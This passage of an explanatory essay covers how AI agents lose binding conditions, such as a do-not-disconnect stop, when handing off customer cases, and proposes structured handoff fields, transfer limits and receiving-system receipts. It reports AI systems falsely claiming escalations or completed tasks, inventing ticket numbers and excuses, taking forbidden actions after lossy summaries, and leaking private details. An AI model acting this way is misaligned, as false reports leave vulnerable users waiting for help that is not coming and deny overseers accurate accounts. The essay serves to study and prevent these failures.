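| Compression that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Copying the blocker directly preserved it every time. Multihop compression deactivated nearly all of the blockers, yet ownership deferral led to about twice as many forbidden actions as compression did. One possible reason is that the executor takes a line such as "approval to be confirmed later" as permission to go ahead, but finds less encouragement in a record with little left in it. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two conditions used different sets of runs, so the comparison is rough.

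The researchers also tried repairing 64 records, nearly all of them damaged. They ran each record through two executor set-ups, making 128 runs. Before the repair, executors chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. With all four fields restored, none did, and the share that recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%. When the researchers restored every field except the stop label, executors chose the forbidden action 7.0% of the time. Leaving out any one of the other fields instead led to no forbidden actions.

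In a related test, adding only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73.4%. Explaining what is missing does little good unless the record also states that the next agent must stop. A summary that merely mentions Joan's oxygen machine has the same flaw. A "do not disconnect" label alone would keep her power on tonight, but nobody would know who should ring her or when the block could end.

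### A good outcome from a bad record

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 records as they were and changed the executor's instructions. When they told it to check for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter instructions brought them to zero. But 95.3% of the records still had a deactivated blocker, which anyone who judged the system only by its final actions would miss. The next agent to use one of those records might not have the same instructions.

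Suppose the billing agent receives a poor record, but Joan accepts a twelve-month payment plan that evening. Disconnection never comes up, and the supplier logs a success. Four months later she misses an instalment, and a collections agent opens the same record. It reads that she has broken a payment plan and would prefer to stay connected. If the supplier had checked only how conversations ended, it would have had no warning that the record was poor.

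Checking the handoff records is therefore worthwhile even before anything has gone wrong. The supplier could sample conversations that contain a binding condition and test whether an agent with only the handoff record would still know what it must not do.

The percentages won't apply to a real supplier because the tasks were synthetic, with a fixed list of actions and no real users. Sun and colleagues chose conditions that put pressure on the blocker, so their results are better evidence of how much damage a bad handoff can do than of how often one happens. They also set up the executor to obey an explicit blocker but proceed despite a caveat. A more cautious executor would do less harm given the same record, as their tests with authorisation checks confirm.

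Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, DeepSeek's V4-Pro in thinking mode chose the forbidden action in 58.3% of runs. GPT-5.4-mini never did, although its records still had a deactivated blocker 22.7% of the time. Newer models may well do better. The pattern also appeared in AutoGen and LangGraph, two widely used frameworks for building agents, but with only eight runs for each condition.

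Joan can also repair the record by mentioning her machine again, which the simulated tasks did not allow. But she has already told the supplier once, and she may reasonably assume that whoever is replying knows about it.

### Two records for Joan

The four fields fit Joan's case easily. Both of these records could come from the same conversation:

| Field | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
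| Stop status | Customer would like to keep her supply on. | STOP: do not disconnect this supply or begin any step towards disconnection. |
| Prerequisite | Mentions an oxygen machine. May be worth checking. | The stop stays until the medical support team has spoken to Joan and made a lasting arrangement for her supply. |
| Responsible authority | Billing to follow up if needed. | Only the duty manager can lift the stop. |
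| Fallback | Offer a payment plan. If there is no agreement, follow the usual debt process. | Pause collection of the £412. Ask how long her back-up oxygen would last. Tell her that nobody will disconnect her over this bill. |

Everything in the bad record is true, but a billing agent could follow it exactly, offer Joan a plan, get no answer because she has gone to bed, and start the usual debt process. "Billing to follow up if needed" also leaves nobody in charge, which is one way customers end up being passed back and forth without getting help.

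The good record should have Joan's own message attached, in case the triage agent has misunderstood her.

Somebody still has to fill in the fields correctly. In the repair experiment, Sun and colleagues knew what the blocker was and wrote it in themselves. The triage agent would have to recognise Joan's remark about the machine as a binding condition, even though she didn't phrase it as an instruction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues partly address this problem by adding a separate step that looks only for the user's constraints, keeps them in their own list, and attaches that list to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints in each of the three kinds of session tested. A supplier could go further and put the stop in its account system, where it would block the disconnection tool regardless of what the billing agent had read.

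A step that searches for restrictions may also report some that don't exist. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small open models on synthetic record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries contained a restriction with no basis in the task, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an approval that nobody had given or that someone had withdrawn. In one case, a colleague had approved a change and later withdrawn that approval, but the summary still listed the change as approved.

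These errors are rare, but a false approval could be very dangerous for Joan. In Chu's tests, replacing false approvals with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. An invented restriction, such as "no payment plan until the account is in her name", would instead harm her by denying her help she could have had.

Chu replaced the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" with one that explained where requirements come from. This cut the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. By the same reasoning, a handoff record should include the source of each restriction, such as the customer's message or a company rule, so that the receiving agent can check it.

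### What hospitals changed

People also leave things out when they brief one another, and hospitals have reduced the harm with a standard format, such as I-PASS, a memory aid for doctors at shift changes. The I stands for illness severity, the P for a summary of the patient, the A for a list of things to do, and the first S for awareness of what might change and a plan for it. The last S stands for synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over summarises the case back to the doctor leaving.

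Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital and her colleagues tested the handoff program with paediatric residents, who are doctors in specialist training, at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares error rates before and after the change across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, according to The Hospitalist. Preventable injuries from errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, according to Medical Xpress (2014), and handovers took no longer than before.

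This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the outcomes were errors in the care of real patients. It doesn't prove that the format alone made the difference, because the hospitals also trained their staff, observed handovers and ran a campaign to keep the new habits going. A before-and-after comparison can also pick up other improvements made at the same time.

Better records don't always lead to measurably better results, either. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of the nine handoff elements they tracked had improved, but they found no significant difference in readmissions or the complications they measured. Such events have many causes, and a study of this size could miss a modest benefit.

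Both I-PASS and the four fields put the next steps and what to do if something goes wrong into the record, instead of leaving the recipient to work them out. But even a complete written record has no equivalent of the receiver's synthesis in I-PASS. A supplier could add one by making the receiving agent restate any binding conditions before it can use its tools. The restatement would have to cover what the agent will not do, because the executor in the vendor example knew that approval was missing and would have passed a simple test of whether it understood the facts.

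### Sending the whole conversation

One objection to the work on summaries is that software may not need them. Doctors summarise because nobody has time to repeat a whole day, but software can copy an entire conversation in an instant, and OpenAI's kit does so by default. Copying also worked in Liu's experiment, where each new agent that received the complete record of earlier lives did as well as the agent that had played them all. Joan's message is three sentences long, so a supplier that summarises it before passing it on takes a risk for almost no benefit.

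A full transcript also contains whatever the first agent got wrong, however. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested what happens when a strong model takes over a task that a weaker one has begun. Their main experiment used 500 coding tasks, with one pair of models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They measured how much of the gap in quality the switch recovered:

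recovery = (score after the switch − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

Recovery of 100% means that the strong model did as well as if it had handled the task from the start. With the full transcript, recovery was 47% for the Anthropic pair and 36% for the OpenAI pair. When the researchers withheld the transcript but kept the weak model's edits to the code, recovery rose to 64% and 84%, respectively. For the Anthropic pair, discarding the first attempt and starting again with the strong model solved still more tasks. It cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, against $1.61 for continuing from the transcript. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the weak model's mistakes may anchor the strong one.

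Joan's supplier should still keep her conversation. In the coding tasks, the strong model could reconstruct most of what it needed from the original task description and the edited files, but Joan's message may be the only record that mentions her oxygen machine.

Ganz and colleagues also tested tasks in which a user reveals the requirements over several turns, which is closer to customer service. A strong Anthropic model given the full transcript recovered 86% of the gap in these tasks. The test favours a strong recipient because the last requirement always arrives after the switch, but the result suggests that the harm in the coding tasks came from the first model's work rather than from length itself. A sensible compromise is to pass on everything Joan wrote and keep the triage agent's conclusions separate, labelled as its own. Ganz and colleagues leave selective handoffs of this kind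 to future research.

Models also use very long histories unevenly. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave a small open model arithmetic problems and an instruction to finish with an answer line in a set format, and put increasing amounts of irrelevant text between the instruction and the problem. At about 63,000 tokens in total (a token is a word or part of one), the arithmetic was about as good as before, but 25.5% of replies left out the answer line, compared with none when there was hardly any extra text.

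Larger models would probably do better, and no ordinary chat is that long. But a supplier could reach that length by attaching years of emails and call transcripts, and customers who have been ill or in debt for years are likely to have long files. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the problem would help. For Joan, that means putting the four fields at the top of the record, where the next agent will act on them, with the conversation underneath.

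### The privacy cost of passing everything on

The full conversation may also contain details the next agent doesn't need. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36 workplace scenarios, some in customer support and medical administration, in which a private detail came with a limit on its use, such as "for the scheduler only". In summaries capped at 25 words, the models kept nearly all the facts needed for the task but entirely dropped 25% to 39% of the limits on use.

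They then tested whether a receiving agent would reveal the private detail to the wrong audience. GPT-5-mini did so in 44 of 48 tests when the detail came with no limit on sharing, in 35 when it came with the words "use discretion", and in 2 when it was explicitly described as confidential. The hint to use discretion helped little, much like the caveats in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

Even with direct access to the full material, with every limit intact, GPT-5-mini revealed the detail in 20 of 48 tests and a DeepSeek model in 11. A stronger model with the raw transcript did so only once, so the risk depends heavily on the model. The most reliable protection was a separate field that listed who could see each fact. When the list was correct, neither GPT-5-mini nor the DeepSeek model revealed the detail. When the researchers made 30% of its labels wrong, the models revealed it in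 11 and 15 tests, respectively.

Joan mentioned her oxygen machine because she needs her electricity on. That doesn't mean she agrees to let a sales agent or an outside debt collector read about her health and her husband's death. The FCA found that some customers already keep quiet about their circumstances. Copying every disclosure to every agent gives them another reason to say nothing, and a handoff record can't protect them if they haven't disclosed anything.

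The triage agent can protect Joan's privacy by passing on the stop without the health details behind it, but removing the stop along with those details would be dangerous. A collections agent needs to be told that it must not disconnect this supply and that only the duty manager can change that, but it doesn't need to be told what illness Joan has. Sun and colleagues' repair experiment gives this some support, because executors still avoided the forbidden action when the researchers didn't restore the prerequisite, although traces of the prerequisite remained in some records. The supplier can keep the medical details in a restricted note for the duty manager and the medical support team, who need them to arrange back-up oxygen. The triage agent can also ask Joan whether it may share what she said about her machine. If she says no, or doesn't answer, it can still pass on the stop.

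## Loops, and escalations that never happen

A good handoff record helps Joan only if somebody who reads it keeps her case. AI agents may instead pass her round in a transfer loop, so that she comes back to an agent she has already dealt with and has made no progress. Or an agent may write that it has passed her to a person when it hasn't contacted anyone.

### How a loop forms

Joan's supplier also has a hardship agent, for customers who can't pay. Suppose its developers have given their agents these rules:

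- Billing agent: change the name on an account only when the balance is zero. Send customers who can't pay to the hardship agent.
- Hardship agent: make arrangements only with the person named on the account. Send name changes to the billing agent.

Joan owes £412 on an account in her late husband's name. The billing agent can't change the name while money is owed, so it sends her to the hardship agent. The hardship agent can only make agreements with the account holder, so it sends her back. Each rule makes sense. The first stops people from escaping a debt by changing the name on the bill, and the second stops strangers from making agreements on somebody else's account. Neither agent has made a mistake, and a more capable model with the same rules could get just as stuck.

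The supplier can look for these gaps before they affect customers. If the transfer rules depend on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the account holder has died, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Software can test them all and list those in which the customer never reaches an agent with the power to act.

Loops also form when a recipient can refuse a case. Suppose the supplier's bereavement team takes only customers who have sent in a death certificate. It marks Joan's case "criteria not met" and returns it to the billing agent. The billing agent's rules haven't changed, so it sends her to the bereavement team again.

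A limit on transfers should break the loop, but the software has to store the count on Joan's case, where every agent can see it, whichever channel she uses. If the software stores the count with the chat session, it resets to zero when her connection drops or when she tries again in the morning. Joan could then go through six transfers over three chats, two in each, and every chat would look normal in the supplier's logs.

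When Joan reaches the transfer limit, the system also needs somewhere to send her. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that in one part of the sample, nearly half ended because the surrounding software stopped them. That is a sensible way to save money in a test, but in a live service Joan would see the chat close. This would happen at the transfer limit if the developer never added the human queue as a destination, or hides it at night.

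### What studies of agent teams have found

MAST, the best-known scheme for classifying how teams of AI agents fail, came from UC Berkeley in 2025. Its categories include restarting a conversation for no good reason, ignoring what another agent has said, withholding information and stopping too early. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents doing diagnostic work and found that verification failures, such as approving a wrong answer, strongly predicted that the whole task would fail.

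*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to agents that act for different people or organisations and can't see one another's files. The study covered more than 2,500 runs, some involving customer service tickets. Some agents kept asking colleagues who had already replied that they were unavailable, and in teams that grew over time this could become an endless loop of inquiries. Lead agents often submitted their work before the colleagues they had contacted replied, especially in larger teams. The software gave them no way to tell a request still in progress from one that would never be answered.

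The same study found no case of an agent checking a colleague's factual claim against the source. If one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others could accept this and stop trying. In Joan's case, the hardship agent might wrongly report that nobody can pause her debt. The billing agent would pass this on to her as fact, and she would have no reason to doubt it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues say that these failures occur, but make no claim about how often. Joan's supplier also has an advantage over the agents in their paper, because it runs all of its own agents and could give them one shared case file.

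*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to a single company. It has 11 agents in six departments, each with tools that the others can't use, and 300 tasks. The best model completed 62% of them. On multi-stage operational tasks, it passed 78% of the stages but finished only 50% of the tasks, because one bad stage was enough to spoil the rest. Agents often left out a necessary transfer, passed on too little, or made the transfer before the work was ready.

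Some agents that couldn't find an existing record created a new one. Joan's case could easily be lost this way, because her second record would have no transfer count and no instruction to keep her power on. Both would be in the first. The strongest models have improved since Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, but even a better model can't act on a record it doesn't find.

Agents may not notice that they are in a loop, or may fail to correct it. In most of the failures in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record of the run already contained evidence that would have stopped the error. Agents detected a problem in a third of the runs, but their response never fixed it. AI tools helped label these runs, so the exact shares may be off. Ordinary software can easily count transfers, so a supplier has little reason to leave that to a language model.

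### The patient whom the receptionist couldn't understand

A user can also get stuck in a loop with a single AI agent. In South Yorkshire, a woman recovering from a stroke tried several times to book a doctor's appointment through Emma, an AI receptionist that answers a surgery's phone. According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, the stroke had left her speech fragmented, and Emma couldn't understand her. Emma also asked her to switch off speakerphone, which she relied on because the stroke had affected her right side and left her with one good hand. She registered with another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system.

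Corbeels (2026), in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, gives her age as 71 and the number of attempts as five, citing an opinion piece by the head of a communications company. Corbeels also points out that the reporting doesn't establish how often such failures happened. But Healthwatch Rotherham, the local patient watchdog, found that Emma handled regional accents and speech impediments badly, and another patient told the watchdog they had hung up without booking anything.

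Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, replied that it trains the system on a wide range of accents, that callers can always ask to speak to staff, and that over 90% of patients say the service has improved. Even if all of this is true, the woman's calls still failed. If Emma can't make out what a caller says, it may not recognise a request for a person either. The route to staff has to work without the ability that has just failed. For example, the system could transfer callers to staff after two replies it can't understand.

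Surgeries have more control over when callers reach a person than many of them realise, according to Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), which covers Emma and similar systems across South Yorkshire. Surgeries can set how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person, and what happens when a caller has no smartphone or internet. Suppliers said that, by default, callers without a smartphone or internet are not automatically put through to a person.

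Surgeries can also keep a bypass list of phone numbers that always ring through to staff. Practice managers called it one of the most valuable things they have, but hardly any patients knew about it. At some surgeries, patients could join only by email or online form, even though the list was a way to avoid using digital systems. Joan's supplier could build its own bypass list from the Priority Services Register, but that wouldn't help her if she had never registered.

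Failed calls are also hard to find in the statistics. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain who hung up after the system repeatedly failed to understand her and then told her to go to A&E. The surgery's reports would list this as an answered call, and a surgery that counts only answered calls can't tell patients who gave up from those who were happy with the system. Patients who move to another practice don't appear in the complaints figures either. Healthwatch acknowledges that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong, and it also heard from plenty of patients, especially younger ones, who preferred the new system.

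### Joan's loop in numbers

A small model shows how agents that each look tolerable can add up to a poor service. All of the figures in it are invented. Each row gives what happens to a customer who has reached that agent:

| Agent | Resolves the case | Customer gives up | Passes to triage | Passes to billing | Passes to hardship | Passes to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | – | – | – | 60% | 40% | – |
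| Billing | 20% | 10% | 20% | – | 50% | – |
| Hardship | 20% | 10% | – | 50% | – | 20% |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of each next step depend only on where the customer is now. To find out how customers end up, it helps to work out first how many times the average customer visits each agent. If *t*, *b* and *h* are the average numbers of visits to triage, billing and hardship, then:

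*t* = 1 + 0.2*b*

*b* = 0.6*t* + 0.5*h*

*h* = 0.4*t* + 0.5*b*

The first line includes a 1 because every customer starts at triage. The other terms count the customers each agent sends on. Solving the equations gives *t* = 1.27, *b* = 1.36 and *h* = 1.19, which total 3.8 agent stages per customer.

Only the hardship agent passes people to a human, and it does so on 20% of visits, so 23.7% of customers (0.2 × 1.19) reach one. Customers give up on 10% of visits to either specialist, so 25.4% of all customers give up. The agents resolve the other 50.8%. Along the way, 41% of customers return to an agent they have already dealt with.

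The supplier's dashboard might show this as a success. Many companies track the containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end without a human taking part. Here the rate is 76.3%, but a third of the customers counted as contained gave up.

Real customers would probably do worse. The model assumes that Joan is as patient on her third visit to billing as on her first, and that the billing agent is equally likely to help her each time. But she would be getting tired, and a case that the agent has already failed to resolve is likely to be hard. Some returns are useful, such as when the hardship agent agrees to lower payments and sends Joan back to billing to set them up. The supplier should therefore count returns without progress separately from those that follow a decision.

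Suppose the supplier now decides that the second transfer in any conversation must go to a human. Triage makes the first transfer as before. Whichever specialist receives the customer resolves 20% of cases and loses 10%, and everyone else goes to a person. A looser version would allow one more transfer between AI agents first:

| Rule | Reaches a human | Gives up | AI resolves the case | Agent stages |
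|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 23.7% | 25.4% | 50.8% | 3.8 |
| Third transfer goes to a human | 55% | 15% | 30% | 2.6 |
| Second transfer goes to a human | 70% | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |

### What the limit costs in staff

With 1,000 conversations a day, the stricter limit raises the number that reach staff from 237 to 700. At 20 minutes each, the additional conversations take about 154 hours of work a day, or some 20 more people on shift. In this model, staff handle three additional conversations for every customer the limit keeps from giving up, and the agents would eventually have resolved the other two. Few companies will pay for the extra staff to do this for every customer with a billing question.

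A supplier could reasonably apply the limit only to people at risk. If 100 of the 1,000 customers are at risk and behave like the rest, the limit adds 46 human conversations, or about 15 hours a day, which requires two more people on shift. Finding those 100 is difficult because many vulnerable customers don't mention their circumstances. Treating a loop as a warning sign would partly address this. A customer who returns to the same agent with nothing resolved needs a different recipient, whether or not anybody has labelled them vulnerable.

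The table also assumes that everybody who joins the human queue gets through. If the queue grows and staffing doesn't, people will give up there instead. If nobody abandons the current queue, the stricter limit would stop reducing the total number of people lost once 22% of those in the longer queue hung up.

One surgery had much the same problem. Cellan-Jones's *Dear AI Emma, you’re fired* describes how patients at the Gordon House practice learned to force Emma to pass them to a receptionist, after which "the queues built back up again". People also began turning up at the surgery hoping for an appointment. The practice decided to end its contract, even though it had consulted other surgeries and run a trial line beforehand. Letting patients transfer to a person only works as well as staffing allows, and many will ask to transfer if nobody wants to use the system.

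Leaving people out doesn't always save money either. One practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster that the price of the AI receptionist would have paid for a full-time member of staff, and another surgery told its patients that the system cost more than a receptionist. Neither surgery had cut reception posts. They had bought the systems because they couldn't answer all their calls or recruit enough people, and a rule that sends more callers to staff doesn't solve either problem. The surgeries where the system worked well had someone who read its output, reported mistakes and checked the fixes, which Healthwatch thought was realistically a full-time job.

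### Keeping the case until someone accepts it

A transfer limit stops Joan from being passed between agents forever, but her case can still be lost in a single handoff. The billing agent transfers her and stops working on the case. The hardship agent never opens it, or refuses it and sends the refusal back to the billing agent, which is no longer checking for replies. Sun and colleagues found that handoff records repeatedly weakened an approval requirement when they left the approval to whoever came next.

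The hospital rule about accepting a patient can also work for AI agents, with an agent remaining the case owner until another party accepts the case. Message queues in software use a similar idea. They pass jobs between programs and can keep each job until the receiving program confirms that it has dealt with it.

For Joan, the rule would work like this:

1. The billing agent offers her case to the hardship agent, along with the instruction not to disconnect her. It remains the owner.
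2. The hardship agent checks that it has the tools and permission to do what the case needs. It restates the instruction and accepts, or it refuses and gives a reason.
3. If it accepts, the case system changes the owner's name in a single step, so that there is never a moment with no owner or with two.
4. If it refuses, or doesn't answer within a minute, the billing agent still owns the case and has to try somewhere else. A refusal counts towards the transfer limit.

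The rule matters most when a case goes to a human queue, because nobody can accept the case until someone has read it. If Joan joins the queue at eleven at night and the office opens at eight, the billing agent owns her case for nine hours. During that time it should keep the block on disconnection, answer her if she writes again, and wake the on-call manager if her situation gets worse. OpenAI's kit has no acceptance step, so a developer would have to build all of this.

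A language model that tends to be agreeable may accept every case it gets, including ones it can't help with. The software should therefore do part of the check itself, for instance by refusing to register an acceptance from an agent that has no tool for pausing a debt. The last recipient also has to be a duty manager who can't refuse a case. Otherwise, if billing, hardship and bereavement all turn Joan down, the rule leaves her with an owner that can't do anything for her.

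The rule must not delay a referral to 999 in an emergency. But the agent should keep Joan's case open afterwards, since she will need electricity when she comes home.

### People who were told that a human was coming

Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died by suicide in July 2025. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his chats with ChatGPT from the hours before his death, and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages, for their CNN article *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*.

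In early July, after he wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT told him it was "letting a human take over from here" and that this person was trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". On the night he died, it again wrote that a human would take over. According to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT does not appear to have had any such feature. It gave him a crisis line number only after another message, about four and a half hours into the conversation.

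OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told CNN that it was reviewing the court filings. It also pointed to its October update to ChatGPT's default model, which came after his death. The false promise of a human is only one part of his parents' suit, which makes much wider allegations about how ChatGPT treated him over many months. The suit may help to settle who is liable for such conversations.

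It is unclear where the promise came from. CNN describes it as a safety feature, and ChatGPT's explanation was that the message is automatic, but a model's generated account of how it works is not reliable evidence. If this was a fixed message, somebody at OpenAI had approved a promise that no one was there to keep. If the model composed it, nothing in the system checked the claim before it reached him. In both cases, a person who believes help is coming may wait for it instead of ringing a helpline or a friend. Nobody can know how he understood the message that night, though he had already learned once that it was untrue.

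The second case had far lower stakes. Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator in Washington State, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to get paid. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported that Meta's AI support agent took him in circles for days. When he asked whether it was really escalating his case, it said that it was and that he should soon hear from a human agent, and it gave him a case number.

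Later he asked whether it had made up the ticket to satisfy him. It replied "Yeah, kinda," and explained that it had generated a fake case ID "to play along". The support agent then offered to try creating a real request.

The confession alone doesn't prove that no ticket existed. He had asked a leading question, and a model that makes up a ticket because a customer wants one might also make up a confession for the same reason. KIRO 7 asked Meta for comment three times over ten days and got no answer by its deadline, so Meta has not said whether there was a ticket. The problem was still unresolved about a month after it began, and somebody fixed it while the station was interviewing him.

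### How a model can announce an escalation without making one

A transfer happens only when the model calls a tool. The model can write "I have escalated this to our team" without calling it, in which case nothing enters a queue. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents that work with business software, calls this an action hallucination, meaning that the agent claims an action that doesn't appear in the record of what it did.

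A language model can easily say it has escalated a case when it hasn't. Models learn from human writing, and when an upset customer demands a manager, a human agent very often replies that they have passed the case on. The human has usually just done so, but a model can learn to write the reply without learning to pass the case on. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that a made-up ticket number is "a fully valid solution" for a system whose training rewards it for satisfying users.

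Escalations can also fail for simpler technical reasons. The developer may have told the agent to reassure customers that the team will follow up but never given it a tool for reaching the team. The tool may have returned an error that the model ignored. Or the model may write something that looks like a tool call but is in the wrong format, so the software treats it as text. Yu and colleagues saw this last fault in one of the models they tested, MiniMax-M2.7.

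Agents also make up transfers to explain delays. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, a banking agent running on the older model GPT-4o told a customer that a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and the billing module was causing a delay. Its instructions mentioned one screen with a loading symbol, but no billing module. The researchers had set the model to always choose its most likely next words, so the false explanation wasn't the result of random choice.

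False claims of success are common in tests of customer service agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Where only the agent could change the customer's records, the agent falsely claimed to have completed the task in 44% to 52% of failed runs. Most of the tasks were things like changing bookings. In a similar set of tests, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes "phantom execution", in which the customer confirms an action and the agent then does nothing.

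In the kind of task where a simulated customer could check the result independently, false claims made up only 3% of failures. The tasks differed in other ways too, so checking may not account for the whole gap. Still, the low figure is encouraging for suppliers that can give customers a way to check.

Having a second AI agent read the conversation is a weaker safeguard. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that language models acting as judges tended to take the first agent's confident wording as evidence that it had done the job. A supervisor agent reading Joan's chat would see a polite message about an escalation and might well mark her case as handled.

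A false claim can also lead to real actions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that hadn't confirmed a flight booking told the user it was complete and put both flights in a real calendar. If Joan's agent wrongly treats her case as escalated, it might close the chat, stop the timer for a reply, and tell the next agent that a manager is dealing with her.

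### Receipts from the receiving system

The remedy is to let only the receiving system confirm a transfer. When it takes in a case, it creates a record and sends back a receipt with the case number, the time and the case's state. The chat software, not the language model, then writes the confirmation the user sees.

Suppose the billing agent tries to pass Joan to the duty manager. If the manager's queue stores her case, it returns a receipt, and the chat software shows her a message such as: "Your case is in the duty manager's queue, number 48213. Nobody has read it yet. We will not disconnect your electricity while you wait." When the manager opens and accepts the case, a second receipt triggers another message with the manager's name.

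If no receipt arrives within a few seconds, the software tells Joan that it could not reach anyone and gives her a phone number that somebody will answer at that hour. The billing agent is still responsible for her case. The message is less welcome than a cheerful promise, but it leaves Joan free to call the number or try her neighbour.

The receipt must come from the receiving system because the sender's records show only that the case was sent. It must also show whether a person has accepted the case or it has only arrived. If a supplier displays "A manager is looking into this" as soon as a case joins the queue, it makes the same false claim as Meta's support agent, even though the case number is genuine.

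The software must also deal with promises that the model writes in its own words. A developer can instruct the model never to announce transfers and can scan its replies for phrases such as "I've escalated", but neither method is fully reliable because there are many ways to imply that help is coming. It is safer to show real confirmations in a separate box that the model can't write in, and to tell users that only that box counts. Fisk Bennett's case number looked convincing because he had nowhere to check it, so a page where users can enter a case number and see its status would also help.

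Afterwards, the supplier can compare the conversations in which an agent told a customer it had escalated the case with the receipts from the human queue. If a conversation has no matching receipt, the customer may still be waiting. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a contract negotiation, where one agent reported "Approved and filed" but another agent found no record of the approval.

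A receipt rules out the situation where Joan thinks a person has her case but nobody at the supplier has heard of it. It doesn't prove that anyone will help. A manager could accept her case and forget about it, or it could reach the queue with no mention of her oxygen machine.

### The routes to people that ChatGPT offers now

According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may show a short message such as "Help is available" when OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, and the user can contact a helpline with one click. OpenAI's partner ThroughLine supplies helplines for the user's location. People in the United States can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, at any time, and the online directory Find A Helpline lists services in other countries.

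These are referrals. OpenAI doesn't share conversations with crisis lines, which are independent of the company, so the counsellor doesn't know what the person has told ChatGPT. Many people will be glad of that privacy, and some would never have written so openly if they thought a stranger might read it. But someone who has finally explained everything to ChatGPT has to explain it again to the counsellor. Alerts to parents of teenage users can also bring in a person.

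In an opinion piece for Police1, a former emergency dispatcher explains that general chatbots such as ChatGPT also can't call or text 911 or silently alert a local emergency centre. Adding this ability would be hard because a chat service often doesn't know where the user is, which local centre to contact, or how the dispatcher could call back. It might also send police to someone's door because of a dark joke or a song lyric.

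The dispatcher outlines four ways to link chatbots to emergency help, including one-tap buttons for calling 911 or a crisis line. Another has the chatbot offer to connect the user to a crisis counsellor. With the user's permission, the counsellor would receive a short summary and a phone number and address the user had registered in advance. The counsellor would then talk to the user and decide whether to send a mobile crisis team or call 911. Unlike the message Zane Shamblin received, this would bring a real person into the conversation, and the chatbot would have no reason to announce the counsellor before they had answered.

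## Who is responsible after the transfer

In the example so far, Joan's supplier runs all of its own AI agents, but it could buy them from other companies. Suppose a software firm provides the triage agent, a debt-support company runs the hardship agent, and both agents use a model from an AI developer. The triage agent sends the hardship agent a summary that leaves out Joan's oxygen machine. The hardship agent offers Joan a payment plan, gets no answer because she has gone to bed, and closes the case. Three weeks later, the supplier's debt process cuts off her electricity. Her back-up cylinder runs out during the night, and an ambulance takes her to hospital.

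Someone who asks who was responsible for this could mean four different things:

| Sense | What it asks | Answer in Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to act now | Who had to help her while there was still time? | Nobody. The triage agent had passed the case on, and the hardship agent had closed it. |
| Causal contribution | Whose actions or omissions made a difference? | All four companies, and also the bank that froze her husband's account |
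| Blame | Who knew, or should have known, and could have acted differently? | Perhaps the manager who approved short summaries to save money |
| Legal liability | Whom can a court order to pay? | Probably the supplier, and possibly others |

The bank helped cause the missed payments by freezing a dead customer's account, but this is normal practice and nobody would blame the bank for it. If Joan's neighbour had rung the supplier's on-call manager that night, the manager would have had a duty to act without having caused anything. The supplier could owe Joan damages even if no individual employee had done much wrong.

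Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, similarly distinguishes contributing to an outcome from having to answer for it. Thompson argues that the two should go together, because penalties are less likely to change behaviour if they fall on people who could not reasonably have thought the matter was their responsibility.

### The argument that nobody answers

It is possible to argue that nobody answers for what happened to Joan:

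1. An AI agent can't deserve blame.
2. No employee of any of the companies saw her case.
3. Each company controlled only a part of what happened.
4. So no one answers for the outcome.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people and companies are responsible only for what they knew about and controlled. Matthias (2004) starts from much the same idea in *The responsibility gap*. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and by following the manual takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is at fault, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is.

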